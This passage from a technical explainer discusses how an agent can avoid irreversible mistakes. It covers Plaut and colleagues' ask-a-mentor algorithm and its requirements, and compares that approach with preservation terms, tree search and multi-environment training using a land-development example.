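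The share of steps on which the agent asks questions falls very slowly when a state has many dimensions. Over a million steps, the formula puts that share at about 3% for n = 1 and 53% for n = 10. The agent would need 10⁴⁴ steps to reach 1% with n = 10. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because some of its calculations take too much computation. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

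### What the mentor has to provide

The mentor must be available whenever the agent asks for help, and must answer before the agent acts. A surgeon supervising a robot can meet this requirement more easily than someone who reads messages the next day. The mentor's answers must also follow a fixed rule based on the current state.

The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, but the theorem guarantees only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor. If the mentor is an open-loop landowner, the agent learns to develop at p = 0.6 and has no regret, though it earns 1.2 instead of 3.0. The algorithm doesn't use rewards, so the agent can't learn from experience that the mentor is wrong. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Kosoy in which a Bayesian agent can do better than its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That method needs a finite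 list of hypotheses.

The agent must also be able to tell when a situation is unfamiliar. Two plots may look alike in the agent's records because the records leave out an old mine under one of them. Local generalization then fails, and the agent copies its earlier advice without asking. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which remains an open problem.

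### Comparing the remedies with a preservation term

| Method | Computation | What the designer must supply | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation term | Little for a simple bonus, more for measures of lost options | A term of the right size for the agent's beliefs and the news it expects | Waiting for news that never comes, or closing an option because the term is too small |
| Tree search | Thousands of simulations per step | A prior that includes the danger | Missing a rare disaster |
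| Training on many environments | Heavy in training, light afterwards | Tasks with a realistic share of permanent losses | Treating a permanent step as reversible |
| Asking for help | Expensive in the existing algorithm | A competent mentor and a reliable measure of similarity | Failing to ask because a danger looks familiar |

A mentor can give the agent new facts, whereas a preservation term and a deeper search use only what it already believes. In the two-period land example at p = 0.6, a perfect planner's average return is 3.0 if news is coming and 1.2 if not. A mentor who reveals the conditions at the start raises it to 6 in either case.

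A designer can add the question to the search tree as another action, with a penalty for asking. The planner would then accept a penalty of up to 3.0 if news was coming, and up to 4.8 if it wasn't. It would ask for facts and do its own planning, so it wouldn't inherit the mentor's open-loop habits. But it would see a reason to ask only about dangers that its prior already included. For other dangers, the agent would still need a rule like Plaut and colleagues', which makes it ask because the situation is new, even when its model shows nothing wrong.
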